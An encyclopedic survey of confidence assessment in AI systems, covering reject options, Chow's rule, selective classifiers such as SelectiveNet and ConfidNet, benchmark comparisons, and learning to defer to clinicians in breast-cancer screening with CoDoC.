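# Separating answer generation from confidence assessment in AI systems

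## What it means to separate the answer from the judgement of its reliability

In artificial intelligence, confidence assessment means estimating how likely a system's output is to be right, or how likely an action is to do harm, before anyone relies on it. Research on it goes back at least to 1970, when it concerned classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that could decline doubtful cases. It now also covers chatbots, programs that write mathematical proofs, and agents that run commands on a computer. In each case, designers can have the model that produces an answer also estimate its reliability, or they can give that job to something else, and it is not obvious which is safer.

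A parent might ask a system that answers medical questions how much paracetamol a child may have, without mentioning the child's weight. The system can name a dose, or it can hold back by saying that it cannot tell, asking for the weight, or passing the question to a pharmacist. Passing a case on is called deferral, and research on learning to defer trains systems to do it well. A system that always holds back is of no use to the parent, but one that never does will sooner or later give a wrong dose in the same assured tone as a right one.

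In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on medical multiple-choice questions. They removed essential details from the questions and, in some versions, added an option to abstain. Models with high accuracy still often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement, so being better at answering questions does not seem to make a model better at abstaining.

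The *actor* is the component that produces the answer or takes the action. The *assessor* is the component that judges how likely the actor's output is to be correct or safe. One model can fill both roles.

### Where the assessor sits

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three architectures by how data flow between the two components during prediction. It calls the assessor the "rejector".

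A *separated* rejector is a filter that screens questions before they reach the actor and shares no information with it. Stopping a question there saves computation if the actor needs a lot of it. Designers can train the filter on its own and attach it to any existing actor, and when the system declines a question, the reason is easy to trace. However, the filter has no access to what the actor would have answered. It can detect that a question about a rare parasite resembles nothing in the training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. It does much worse at ambiguity rejection, where the question looks ordinary but the symptoms fit two diagnoses about equally well, because catching those cases would require it to reproduce the actor's behaviour without observing it.

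With a *dependent* rejector, the actor answers first. The rejector then receives the output, usually as a confidence score, and releases the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. Chow's rule, from 1970, gives the best threshold for the ideal case in which the actor's probabilities are exact. This design makes ambiguity rejection possible and can still be added to a finished model. But the rejector is only as good as the score, which is high when the actor is confidently wrong. Also, if the actor is trained before the rejector, it trains on cases the rejector will later discard, and it might have learned the remaining cases better without them.

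An *integrated* rejector is part of the actor. A single model takes in the question and returns either an answer or a refusal, with refusal as one more possible output. Training develops both abilities together for the task, so this design can outperform the other two. Building it requires detailed knowledge of the actor and sometimes a new learning algorithm. After training, nobody can tell the contributions of the two roles apart, and changing how often the model declines may require retraining.

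Language models do not fit this scheme neatly. A chatbot that writes "I don't know" in place of an answer has an integrated rejector. If a developer instead takes the finished answer and asks the same chatbot whether it is true, the data flow as in a dependent rejector, although there is no second model. Conversely, Hendrickx and colleagues describe two neural networks that learn together under one training objective and then run independently. The data flow alone is therefore not enough to determine how separate two components are.

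### Four things that can be separate

Software engineers faced a similar problem in defining what makes a reviewer independent. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which covers the agency's programme of independent verification and validation, uses a three-part definition from the engineering association IEEE. Technical independence means that reviewers assess the product with their own expertise. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine and how. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the review budget. A review team can easily have technical independence without financial independence.

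For AI systems, four properties matter. The most familiar is that the assessor has different *weights*, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls this model independence and describes it as review by a different model, typically from another developer. Song adds that it does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. Model independence is also hard to study in isolation, because a new reviewer model differs from the old one in ability as well as origin, and may find more mistakes just because it is the better model.

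An assessor can also have different *information*. It may have less than the actor, such as the answer without the reasoning behind it, or more, such as a reference text or a test result. This kind of separation needs no second model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate an action either in the conversation where it arose or in a new one, where it appeared as material from the user. Only the setting of the action changed, not the weights. Song's framework divides this kind of separation further, according to whether the reviewer lacks the conversation that produced the work, the memory of its own earlier reviews, or the original request.

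Then there is the *training reward*, the score that training pushes a model to increase. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, while a mistake and an abstention both earn nothing. Guessing is then always at least as good as silence. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rule that removes this incentive. For a chosen threshold τ between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a mistake loses τ, and an abstention earns zero. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

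$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau,$$

so answering pays only when *p* is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one costs 0.85. That rule changes the reward but leaves the actor and the assessor under the same one. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) contains a proposal to split them: a verification component whose reward does not depend on how well the model does its main task, so that the model gains nothing on the task by overstating its reliability. The same paper cautions that a component of this kind needs access to the model's internal state or to outside facts, since text alone can mislead whatever the reward.

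The last property is *authority*, which is whether the actor can alter or overrule the assessor. A confidence figure printed under an answer has no authority, and neither does a reviewer whose comments a coding agent may ignore. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a classifier checks certain actions before they run and can block them. Computer security has long had demanding requirements for such a gate: every request must pass through it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it should be small enough for people to analyse.

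A system can have some of these properties and lack others, so calling every such system "a separate checker" would hide most of the differences between them. Khullar and colleagues' fresh conversation changes only the information available to the model. Terven and colleagues' answer selector shares most of its weights with the actor, since both start from the same base model and the selector adds only a small set of trained parameters. But the selector has its own training objective, receives the candidate answer along with the question, and alone determines whether the user gets that answer. A second model from another company might read the first model's whole conversation, including its justifications, and then offer advice. It would have entirely different weights, but no separate information and no power to block the answer.

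### Measuring an assessor

Suppose the medical system receives 1,000 questions and the actor answers 800 of them correctly. Without an assessor, users get 200 wrong answers, an error rate of 20%. Now suppose an assessor passes 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
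| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, here 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those answers, here 60 out of 820, or 7.3%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines selective risk more broadly as the average loss over the cases the system answers, so that some errors can count for more than others. This average equals the error rate when every error counts the same.

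Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone, because a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering only the easiest question. Designers therefore tend to set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. In the example, the assessor removes 140 wrong answers but also 40 right ones. This is an improvement unless the benefit of a right answer is more than three and a half times the harm of a wrong one. But if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about thirteen times the benefit of a right one, the 60 remaining errors outweigh the 760 correct answers and the system should not answer at all.

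Two further measures describe the assessor's mistakes. The *false-negative rate* is the share of bad outputs it lets through (30% here), and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good outputs it blocks (5%). Anthropic uses the terms this way for dangerous and harmless actions. Other authors, including Terven and colleagues, treat a correct answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two terms.

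Unlike these rates, selective risk also depends on the actor. Suppose the questions get harder, so that the actor gets only 400 in 1,000 right, but the assessor's two rates stay the same. The assessor then releases 380 right answers and 180 wrong ones, which makes the selective risk 32%, although the assessor is as good as before.

Most assessors produce a score, and someone then picks the cut-off. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score independently of the cut-off. It is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the assessor in the example gives only a pass or a block, its AUROC is 0.825, because it ranks the pair correctly in 66.5% of draws and gives both answers the same verdict in another 32%, which count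 half.

*Calibration* is a different virtue. It means that stated confidence agrees with the actual frequency of being right. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, about 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should turn out correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *n* predictions into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

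$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the *m*-th group and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in it. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a small example with nine predictions and five groups. The three predictions in the highest-confidence group have an average confidence of 0.87, but only two are right, so the gap is 0.20. The weighted sum of this gap and the smaller gaps in the other groups gives an ECE of about 0.104. The result depends on where the group boundaries lie, so ECE figures from different studies are comparable only if the groupings are too.

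A low ECE does not show that an assessor can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An assessor that gave every one of the 1,000 medical answers a confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE of zero, because 80% of them are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and any cut-off that withheld the wrong answers would also withhold all the right ones. Conversely, an assessor that gave every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 would rank them perfectly, but its scores would be poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right.

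Experiments by Terven and colleagues show the practical effect of this difference. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, to judge its own answers to trivia questions, and released an answer when its score exceeded a threshold. They then rescaled the scores to match observed accuracy, which left the ranking and the AUROC of 0.779 unchanged. Averaged over two thresholds, the share of answers released nevertheless fell from 71.0% to 20.2%, and the error rate among them fell from 35.7% to 23.0%. The raw scores had been too high, so far too many answers had exceeded the thresholds.

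Calibration on one set of questions also may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues fitted a filter to a set of trivia questions. With the threshold at 0.65, at most 35% of the answers a calibrated filter releases should be wrong. On the trivia set, 23.0% were wrong, but on a second set, from NQ-Open, 63.2% were. Part of that second figure is due to automatic grading, which rejected some valid answers. Still, a medical system calibrated on one clinic's patients faces the same kind of risk when it is used on another's.

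### Correct answers and safe actions

So far "bad output" has meant a wrong answer, but a system can have other reasons not to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sorts all the reasons into three groups. The question may have no answer as it stands, like the one about the child's dose. The model may be likely to get it wrong. Or the question or the answer may conflict with human values, including safety. For example, if someone asks the medical system what dose of a drug would be fatal, the reply could be harmful because it is accurate.

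The difference between correctness and safety grows when a system acts. If a user tells a coding agent to tidy up old branches (parallel versions of a project) and the agent deletes those on the shared server, the command may run exactly as intended, but no test of the code can show whether the user authorised it. An assessor of correctness can often learn from an answer key or a test suite, while an assessor of safety has to consider what the user permitted, what the action would affect and whether anyone could undo it. Medical classifiers and proof checkers need judgements of correctness, and a gate on an agent's commands needs judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues asked their models for both, with separate ratings for a piece of code's correctness and its risk.

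The same measures apply to answers and actions, but the numbers can differ greatly because dangerous actions may be much rarer than wrong answers. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands are dangerous, and that the assessor has the same error rates as in the medical example. It stops 14 of the dangerous commands and lets 6 run. It also stops 49 harmless ones, so more than three quarters of its interruptions are false alarms. Only 0.6% of the commands that run are dangerous. That would be an excellent error rate for a medical question service, but it may not be for an agent if one of those six commands erases a database that has no backup.

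## Classifiers that may decline to answer

Most classifiers give every category a score that looks like a probability, so a threshold on the top score provides a ready-made dependent rejector. Much of the research on such systems concerns whether a second component, built to judge the classifier, does better than this threshold.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the ideal case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*. For a given input, let $p_{\max}$ be the true probability of the likeliest class. Naming that class is wrong with probability $1-p_{\max}$, so this is also its expected cost, and naming any other class costs at least as much. Declining costs *c* whatever the input. Answering is therefore the better choice when

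$$1-p_{\max}\le c,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_{\max}\ge 1-c.$$

With *c* = 0.2, the system should answer only if its most probable class has a probability of at least 0.8. If a picture from a wildlife camera shows a fox with probability 0.70, a badger with 0.25 and a cat with 0.05, the answer "fox" has an expected loss of 0.30, which is more than the 0.2 for declining, so the system should decline. If the probability of a fox is 0.85, the expected loss is 0.15 and the system should answer. With only two classes and a *c* of 0.5 or more, declining is never better than answering, because even a random guess has an expected loss of no more than 0.5. Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, which removes the incentive to guess, has the same cut-off, with τ = 1 − *c*.

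*Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* proves that the same kind of rule is optimal when designers set a maximum selective risk instead of a penalty for declining.

If the probabilities are exact, a separate assessor looking at the same picture can add nothing, because $p_{\max}$ is already the chance that the answer is right given the input. To do better, the assessor would need information that the classifier lacks, such as another picture of the same animal. Exact probabilities would also make labelled test data unnecessary for estimating the error rate, since Chow showed that this rate can be calculated from how the share of declined cases changes with the threshold.

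Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class. If a classifier overstates the probability of foxes by 0.1 and understates the probability of badgers by 0.1, cut-offs of 0.9 for foxes and 0.7 for badgers have the same effect as a cut-off of 0.8 on the true probabilities. This method still relies on the classifier's own scores, and it works only if the errors follow a pattern that the thresholds can correct.

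### A predictor and a rejector as a pair

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri raised a more basic objection in *Learning with Rejection* (2016). Training chooses a classifier from a limited family of functions, such as those that divide the inputs with a straight line. The best member of that family may give many right answers and still have a score that is useless for deciding when to decline. The paper illustrates this with an example that has a single input variable.

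Suppose a laboratory device gives readings from 0 to 10. Patients with readings above 6 always have a certain disease, and patients with readings between 4 and 6 never do. Below 4 the sensor is unreliable, and half the patients have the disease. The device tests 1,000 patients, with 100 in each unit of the scale. A classifier can use only one cut-off, labelling patients above it "ill" and those below it "healthy", and its score is the distance between the reading and the cut-off. The best cut-off is 6, which produces 200 errors, all among the 400 patients with readings below 4.

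A reading of 5.9 then gets almost the lowest possible score, although the answer is certain to be right, while a reading of 0.5 gets one of the highest, although the answer has only a 50% chance of being right. With *c* = 0.2, answering every case and declining every case both give a total loss of 200, and every threshold in between gives a higher loss. But if the system has a second function, just as simple as the first, that declines all readings below 4, it declines 400 cases and makes no errors, for a loss of 80. Retraining the classifier with rejection in mind can reduce the loss to 120 at best, by moving the cut-off to 3 and declining the 600 cases within 3 units of it.

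A better conversion from readings to probabilities would be enough here, because the reading itself shows whether the sensor was in its unreliable range, but this does not work in general. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) describe points spread evenly over a disc that is crossed by two straight lines. Labels are random on one side of the first line, and on the other side the second line determines them. A linear predictor and a linear rejector solve this problem exactly. Mao and colleagues used the example against designs that treat "decline" as one more class with its own linear score, which cannot reproduce the random region. The example also shows the limits of recalibration, because if the lines cross at right angles in the centre, a point's distance from the second line carries no information about which side of the first line it is on.

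The objection does depend on the limited family. A classifier flexible enough to learn the true probabilities would give every reading below 4 a probability of 0.5, and Chow's rule would decline those readings. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much the restriction matters in practice. Cortes and colleagues compared their pair with a method that thresholds the classifier's score, using seven small public datasets and *c* = 0.25. The pair had a lower average cost on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. When they adjusted the other method's threshold so that both declined equally often, the pair had a lower error rate among answered cases on all seven datasets, for instance 3.0% against 13.5% on *skin*. On the *liver* dataset, however, the pair declined 98% of the cases.

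That method trains the predictor and the rejector together, but Mao and colleagues also tried training them in sequence. They first trained an ordinary classifier and left it unchanged. They then trained the rejector with a loss that combines a penalty for accepting an input the classifier gets wrong and a smaller penalty, proportional to *c*, for declining any input. On three image datasets, sequential training gave a lower average loss than joint training: 0.94% against 2.22% on SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), 3.31% against 3.64% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), and 9.23% against 14.99% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories).

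This is confounded evidence against joint training, because the joint version used a loss function that is notoriously hard to optimise, while the sequential version could use the standard one. But it means designers can add a good rejector to a finished classifier, which is useful when retraining the classifier would take too many resources.

### SelectiveNet

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) brought joint training to deep neural networks. They compare the idea to an exam where students choose five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably score higher than one who has to study all ten. Similarly, a network that will decline the hardest cases does not need to use capacity on them.

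An image first passes through a shared body, a long series of layers that turn pixels into more useful features. Three small output parts, or heads, receive these features. The *prediction head* gives a probability for each class. The *selection head* gives a number between 0 and 1, and in the basic design the system answers if this number is above 0.5. The *auxiliary head* also predicts the class but is used only during training.

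The designer chooses a target coverage *t* in advance. Write $f(x_i)$, $g(x_i)$ and $h(x_i)$ for the outputs of the prediction, selection and auxiliary heads on training image *i*, whose label is $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss for a prediction. Coverage during training, $\hat\phi$, is the average of $g$ over the *m* images. The network then minimises

$$\alpha\left[\frac{\frac1m\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\hat\phi}+\lambda\,\max(0,\,t-\hat\phi)^2\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1m\sum_i \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

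The fraction is the selective risk on the training images. If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, accepting all of them gives an average of 0.575, and rejecting the last one lowers it to 0.1. With the fraction alone, the network could achieve a low loss by accepting a single easy image. The second term prevents this by penalising coverage below the target, and it adds nothing when coverage is above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so with a target of 0.80, coverage of 0.79 adds 0.0032 to the loss and coverage of 0.70 adds 0.32.

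The last term trains the auxiliary head on every image, including those the selection head rejects. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of images, possibly the wrong one, before the body had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv weighted the two halves of the loss equally (α = 0.5).

Training alone does not guarantee the chosen coverage on new images. A network with a target of 75% answered 80.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. To correct this, developers can run the trained network on fresh, unlabeled images and set the threshold so that the target share passes. With 5,000 such images, coverage will be within two percentage points of the target with a probability of at least 95%.

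Geifman and El-Yaniv mainly compared SelectiveNet with *softmax response*, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists as the first method for selective classification. Softmax is the final step that turns a network's raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to one, and softmax response is the largest of these numbers. The method is Chow's rule with the network's estimates in place of the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 2.43% and softmax response 2.89%, or about 219 errors instead of 260 among 9,000 answers. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. On the house numbers at 95% coverage, there was no real difference.

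Later designs had lower reported error rates. Deep Gamblers adds abstention as an extra class, and a fixed payoff controls how readily the network abstains. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) also uses an extra class but takes the network's earlier predictions into account during training. In that paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, the error rates were 1.93% for self-adaptive training and 2.19% for Deep Gamblers. But these networks also made fewer errors than SelectiveNet when they answered everything, so part of the gain came from better classifiers.

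### The selection head against the ordinary class score

SelectiveNet's results are similarly ambiguous. It was compared with a different network, trained to answer every case, so its advantage could have come from the selection head or from a prediction head that joint training had improved. In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the two by training networks such as SelectiveNet in the usual way, then ignoring the dedicated selection mechanism and ranking the answers by softmax response. This ranking selected answers better than the dedicated mechanism did, and they concluded that the selection mechanism should come from the classifier itself.

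Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated the comparison and then tried to rescue the selection head. Their results show the error rate, in per cent, among the answered cases:

| Dataset and coverage | SelectiveNet, selection head | SelectiveNet, softmax response | SYNC, selection head | SYNC, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 17.66 | 16.40 | 17.34 | 15.97 |
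| CIFAR-100, 70% | 12.14 | 8.90 | 9.31 | 8.13 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 10.38 | 4.18 | 3.96 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 9.00 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 16.27 | 15.69 | 14.79 | 15.17 |
| ImageNet-100, 70% | 8.27 | 8.45 | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 5.51 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
| ImageNet-100, 10% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The first two columns of figures come from the same network giving the same answers, so any difference between them comes from the assessor. On CIFAR-100, the selection head hardly picks out the safest cases. When the system answers only one image in ten, 9% of the answers are wrong, against 1.1% with softmax response. The gap is smaller on ImageNet-100, which has larger pictures, and the two are nearly equal on a dataset of car models. Deep Gamblers does much worse with its own abstention score than with softmax response. On ImageNet-100, its error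 rate is 20.8% when it answers everything and 18.9% when it answers half the cases. With softmax response on the same network, the error rate for half the cases is 6.2%.

Mishra and colleagues blame the training data. The selection head uses losses on the training set to learn which images to reject, but a large network may eventually classify nearly all of those images correctly. The head then has too few mistakes to learn from and cannot identify which new images will be difficult. This could affect any assessor that learns from an actor's performance on the actor's own training data.

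Their remedy, the SYNC loss, adds one more term to SelectiveNet's training objective. If *s* is the softmax response for an image, the term is

$$\mu\,\bigl(g(x)-s(x)^{\gamma}\bigr)^2,$$

which penalises the selection head for disagreeing with the prediction head's confidence. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The exponent γ reshapes the target: a softmax response of 0.8 becomes 0.89 with γ = 0.5 and 0.57 with γ = 2.5. The term also affects the prediction head, so each head moves towards the other.

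On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, the selection head's error rate fell from 10.38% to 3.96%, although softmax response still did slightly better. On ImageNet-100, the new selection head was better than softmax response at most levels of coverage. The results are sensitive to γ, however. At 60% coverage on CIFAR-100, the head's error rate was 6.2% with γ = 0.5 and 12.8% with γ = 2.5. The method also makes the assessor somewhat less independent, since it improves the assessor by training it to agree with the actor's confidence. When the prediction head is confidently wrong, the extra term pushes the selection head to accept the answer.

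### ConfidNet, a confidence network trained afterwards

ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes the opposite approach and trains the assessor to give low confidence to the classifier's wrong answers, even when the classifier's own confidence is high. Pugnana and colleagues explain that softmax response can be high for both right and wrong answers. If a classifier gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog", its softmax response is 0.90, but the probability it gives to the *true* class is only 0.08, which would be a much better warning that the answer is wrong. If the true class has a probability above one half, the answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate the probability the classifier gives it.

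Designers first train an ordinary classifier. To build a second network, they keep the classifier's earlier layers fixed, replace the last layers with new ones, and train these to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and that probability. In the example, the second network should output 0.08 for the picture of the dog. It has its own final layers and training objective, and its training cannot change the classifier's answers. But it still relies on features that the classifier learned for another purpose. If those features do not distinguish the dog from a cat, the second network will have trouble detecting the mistake.

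The assessor may also have too few mistakes to learn from if it trains on images that the classifier was trained on. Franc and colleagues (2023) avoid this in two methods, REG and SELE, by training the classifier on one half of the data and the assessor on the other. The assessor then learns from realistic mistakes, but the classifier gets only half the data.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

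Most of these methods performed best in the papers that introduced them, but those papers compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, with target coverages from 70% to 99%. They used five criteria: the error rate among answered cases, how closely coverage matched the target, whether the methods declined some classes more than others, how well they kept to a maximum error rate, and how they handled inputs unlike the training data.

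No method was clearly best on error rate. An ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points, with their average softmax response as the confidence score, always ranked first. But at every level of coverage, at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain softmax response on a single network came second on average. Pugnana and colleagues measured errors relative to a classifier that always names the most common class. On tasks with more than two classes and 70% coverage, the ensemble's errors were 11.7% of that baseline, and the single network's were 12.7%.

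Several methods with dedicated assessors did significantly worse than the best methods at least once, including SelectiveNet, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, REG and SELE. REG and SELE were the two worst on tasks with more than two classes. SelectiveNet never did significantly worse than the best methods when softmax response replaced its selection head, but a variant with a modified loss did, even with softmax response.

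For designers of image classifiers, this is a good reason to try the ordinary class score before building anything else. It is weaker evidence about separation itself, because each method trains its own classifier, so a low error rate may be due to a better actor, a better assessor or both. Each assessor also judged the same picture or table row as its classifier, with no extra information. The benchmark used one network architecture per dataset and no text, so it is weak evidence about language models.

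Different methods did best on the other criteria. Coverage was usually close to the target, but on seven two-class tasks with a rare class, most methods declined to answer disproportionately often on cases from that class. SelectiveNet was the worst. At a target coverage of 70%, the rare class's share of the answered cases was on average 37.5% of its share in the data. At that ratio, if 20% of patients had a disease, they would make up 7.5% of the cases the system answered. Two methods designed for unbalanced classes avoided the problem almost entirely.

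When Pugnana and colleagues set the error limit at a tenth of the baseline's error rate, the ensemble with softmax response stayed well below the limit while answering about 48% of the cases. REG's error rate was nearly three times the limit.

For the last criterion, the image classifiers were given pictures made of random pixels. A good assessor should decline all of them, but no method did so on every dataset. On one set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise pictures. Softmax response is particularly weak here because the class probabilities must sum to one even if the picture belongs to no class. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* identifies another weakness, which is that the score depends on the scale of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a softmax response of 0.67, and doubling them raises it to 0.87, although the order of the classes and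 the relative gaps between them stay the same. The paper proposes scores that use the margins between the raw logits instead.

An ensemble again handled random-pixel images best, but with a different score, based on how uncertain its member networks were and how much they disagreed. Averaged over all target coverages, it accepted 22% of these images, while the ensemble with softmax response accepted 35%. On ordinary test data, softmax response did better, and the score based on uncertainty and disagreement was among those that did significantly worse than the best methods. Both scores can be applied to the same networks and answers, so the better choice depends on whether the main risk is a difficult picture or one that does not belong to any class.

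## Breast-cancer screening: deciding when to hand a case to a clinician

When an AI declines to read a mammogram (a breast X-ray), a person has to read it instead, and that person also makes mistakes. Chow's rule ignores this because it assigns the same penalty to every declined case. Learning to defer replaces that fixed penalty with the chance that the person will get the particular case wrong. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) credits Madras and colleagues with the first such framework, published in 2018. According to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick's summary of that work in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), taking the expert's strengths and biases into account can make the whole system more accurate and fairer than plain rejection does.

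### The rule for deferring

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for the case in which every mistake costs the same. Let *x* be the image, *Y* the true diagnosis and *M* the clinician's answer. The system should defer when

$$P(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x).$$

The left side is the chance that the clinician is right about an image like this one, and the right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. Suppose the model's best answer is "no cancer", with a 60% chance of being right, and clinicians are right about 55% of such images. The model should answer. If its answer has a 95% chance of being right and clinicians are right 99% of the time, it should defer. Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for declining would wrongly defer in the first case and wrongly answer in the second.

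The rule can also account for the clinician's time. If each reading counts as 0.05 of a mistake, the clinician's advantage of four percentage points in the second case is too small to justify deferral.

Clinicians may also know things that the image does not show, such as the patient's history, so they can do better than even a perfect model of the image. The assessor does not have this information when it decides whether to hand the case to a clinician.

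### Training together or adding the rule later

Mozannar and Sontag train the actor and the assessor as one network. It has an output for each diagnosis and one more for "defer", and a softmax turns them into shares $q$. The training data contain a clinician's answer to each case as well as the truth, and the loss for one case is

$$-\log q_Y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[M=Y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term raises the share of the correct diagnosis, and the second raises the share of "defer", but only if the clinician was right, since $\mathbb{1}[M=Y]$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model with the lowest possible average loss follows the best rule. If the chance of cancer is 0.3, the chance of no cancer 0.7 and the clinician's chance of being right 0.9, the ideal shares are these numbers divided by their sum, which gives 0.16 for cancer, 0.37 for no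 cancer and 0.47 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, as the rule requires.

The alternative is to train a classifier as usual, estimate separately how often clinicians are right, and compare that estimate with the classifier's confidence. As with declining to answer, joint training helps only when the classifier cannot learn the true probabilities, since the best diagnosis for one image does not depend on who reads the others.

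Mozannar and Sontag use two groups of patients to show that training a classifier and its deferral rule together can lead to fewer mistakes than adding deferral afterwards. In a simplified version of their example, high readings on a test indicate disease in 600 patients from one clinic and health in 400 patients from another, and the classifier must apply the same rule to everyone. Trained alone, it learns the rule that suits the 600. The clinician is always right about the 600 but right about only half of the 400. Adding deferral afterwards sends the 400 to the clinician, who makes 200 mistakes. Joint training would fit the classifier to the 400 and send the 600 to the clinician, which leaves no mistakes.

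*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analyses how large this gap can become. Its theorem concerns the worst case, but an experiment on CIFAR-10's small images suggests that the gap is more general. A joint loss can still be hard to optimise in practice, as it was in Mao and colleagues' experiments. In hospitals, practical limits often decide the choice anyway, because manufacturers may supply diagnostic AI locked, so that nobody else can retrain it.

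### CoDoC: a small assessor for a locked model

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is an assessor for such locked models. Researchers at Google and its partners published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes the design in detail.

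To train CoDoC, developers need the diagnostic AI's score for each past case, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), along with the clinician's opinion and whether the patient actually had the disease, as established by a biopsy, for instance. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred cases are typically enough. Once trained, CoDoC receives only the AI's score for a new image and either accepts the AI's opinion or passes the image to clinicians.

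CoDoC works out whether the AI or clinicians do better in each range of the AI's scores. Suppose the AI recommends further tests only above a score of 0.5, so it clears every woman below that. Among past cases scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 there are 200 women, 10 of them with cancer. Clinicians found 7 of these cancers and recalled 12 healthy women. Below 0.1 there are 5,000 women, 2 of them with cancer. Clinicians found 1 of these cancers and recalled 250 healthy women. If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, clinicians do better in the upper range and the AI does better in the lower one. CoDoC's *advantage function* is the difference in performance between the two at each score. Typically, the system uses the AI's decision at very low and very high scores and defers to clinicians in between.

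With few cancers in the data, many different boundaries fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data by counting each case a little towards neighbouring scores too, and the smoothed curves give definite boundaries. On the large British dataset, CoDoC performed almost the same as a simple search for the best thresholds, but it did better on one American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

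CoDoC is a dependent rejector with its own parameters and training objective. Unlike ConfidNet, it uses nothing from inside the model, so it is easy to attach to products from different manufacturers. But this also means it always makes the same decision for two women with the same score, even if one image contains something an experienced radiologist would recognise at once.

### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

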